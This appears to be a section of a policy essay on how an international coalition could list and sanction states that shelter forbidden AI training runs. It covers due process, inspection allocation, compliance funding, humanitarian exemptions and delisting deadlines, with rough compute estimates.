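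### Safeguards and what they cost

Before a country is listed, it should see the evidence against it and have time to reply. The delay matters more for AI than for money laundering, because 1,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization could finish a forbidden training run during a 30-day hearing. The coalition could withhold new chip deliveries during that time but keep the accusation confidential, so that other suppliers don't leave before the country has replied. A wrongly accused country would then lose a month of deliveries.

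Governments need published criteria to know what to fix, and suppliers need them to know what a listing means. But a haven can also use the criteria to work out how to pass, as the tax havens did by signing treaties with one another. The coalition could publish the standard and the consequences of failing it, while keeping secret which sites inspectors will visit.

The criteria should also distinguish states with weak administration from states that deliberately shelter forbidden work. The EU's list puts all its countries in one category, so in 2020 Mongolia appeared alongside North Korea. An AI coalition could reserve the word "haven" for states where there is evidence of forbidden work, and offer help to states that only lack inspectors.

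**Equal review of powerful states.** Reviewers could divide part of their time according to each country's computing power. On the 2025 estimates, out of every 100 days divided this way, the United States would receive about 75, China 15 and everyone else 10. This would address the charge of bullying small states and put inspectors where most of the chips are. But the US and Chinese governments would have to let foreigners see more of their most valuable data centres, and either might refuse to join on those terms. Reviewers would also need to reserve separate time for suspicious sites in small states, because a forbidden run needs only a tiny fraction of the world's chips.

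The World Bank's Pacific project gives an idea of what help with compliance costs. When the World Bank announced it in 2024, the project had $68 million in funding and covered seven countries and a regional organisation (The Star, *World Bank approves $68 million cross-border bank lifeline for remote Pacific Islands*, 2024). Solomon Islands has since joined (World Bank, *Solomon Islands Joins Regional Initiative to Safeguard Financial Lifelines*, 2025). The project pays for an emergency standby service for correspondent banking and for better controls against money laundering.

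A similar AI fund could train customs officers, pay for a shared register and keep a backup cloud supplier under contract. Pooling resources would help, since few Pacific countries need their own full-time chip inspector. But the subsidy might never end. Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, said the Pacific project had to "get past the subsidy to a business rationale", and that the countries could do this only by working together.

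The coalition could promise that people in a listed country could keep using lawful AI models. Suppose five million people each use 5,000 tokens a day, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 90 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per token. If an H100 chip runs at 10% of its peak speed on this work, the country needs about 520 of them. At the November rental price of $3.92 an hour, they would cost about $18 million a year, or $3.60 a person. The country would need more chips to handle busy hours.

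The coalition should provide this service from data centres in member states. If it shipped the 520 chips instead, the country could use them to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months. But remote service would make the country dependent on foreign companies, which would receive its citizens' questions and data and could switch the service off. Contracts with several suppliers in different member states would reduce that dependence but not remove it.

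**Humanitarian exemptions.** Hospitals, schools and aid agencies should keep receiving services even if the coalition cuts off everyone else. A statement of principle is unlikely to be enough, as FATF's guidance to banks has shown. Suppliers would need a written promise that regulators will not fine them for serving an exempt customer if they carried out a few simple checks.

The coalition could make those checks cheaper by exempting any listed organisation that uses no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters. A developer might abuse this exemption by setting up 100 false charities, which together could rent 1,600 chips, enough to complete a forbidden training run in about 18 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Cloud companies would therefore have to watch for accounts that constantly exchange data or share a source of payment, and some real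 charities would face questions.

The listing decision should state what the government must do to get off the list, who will check it and by when. The coalition also needs its own deadlines. Under the method the EU adopted in 2020, a country can stay on the EU's list even after FATF has cleared it, according to RUSI's *The European Commission Relaunches its List of Countries Regarded as High Risk* (2020). A government that finishes one plan and then receives another has less reason to hurry the next time.

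If a country reported that it had finished and the coalition failed to send inspectors within, say, 90 days, chip deliveries could resume in small batches. This would force the coalition to keep enough inspectors available, but it would sometimes benefit a government that had hidden something. Surprise visits over the next two years would limit that risk and show whether the country's new inspectors were still at work after the coalition stopped paying attention.
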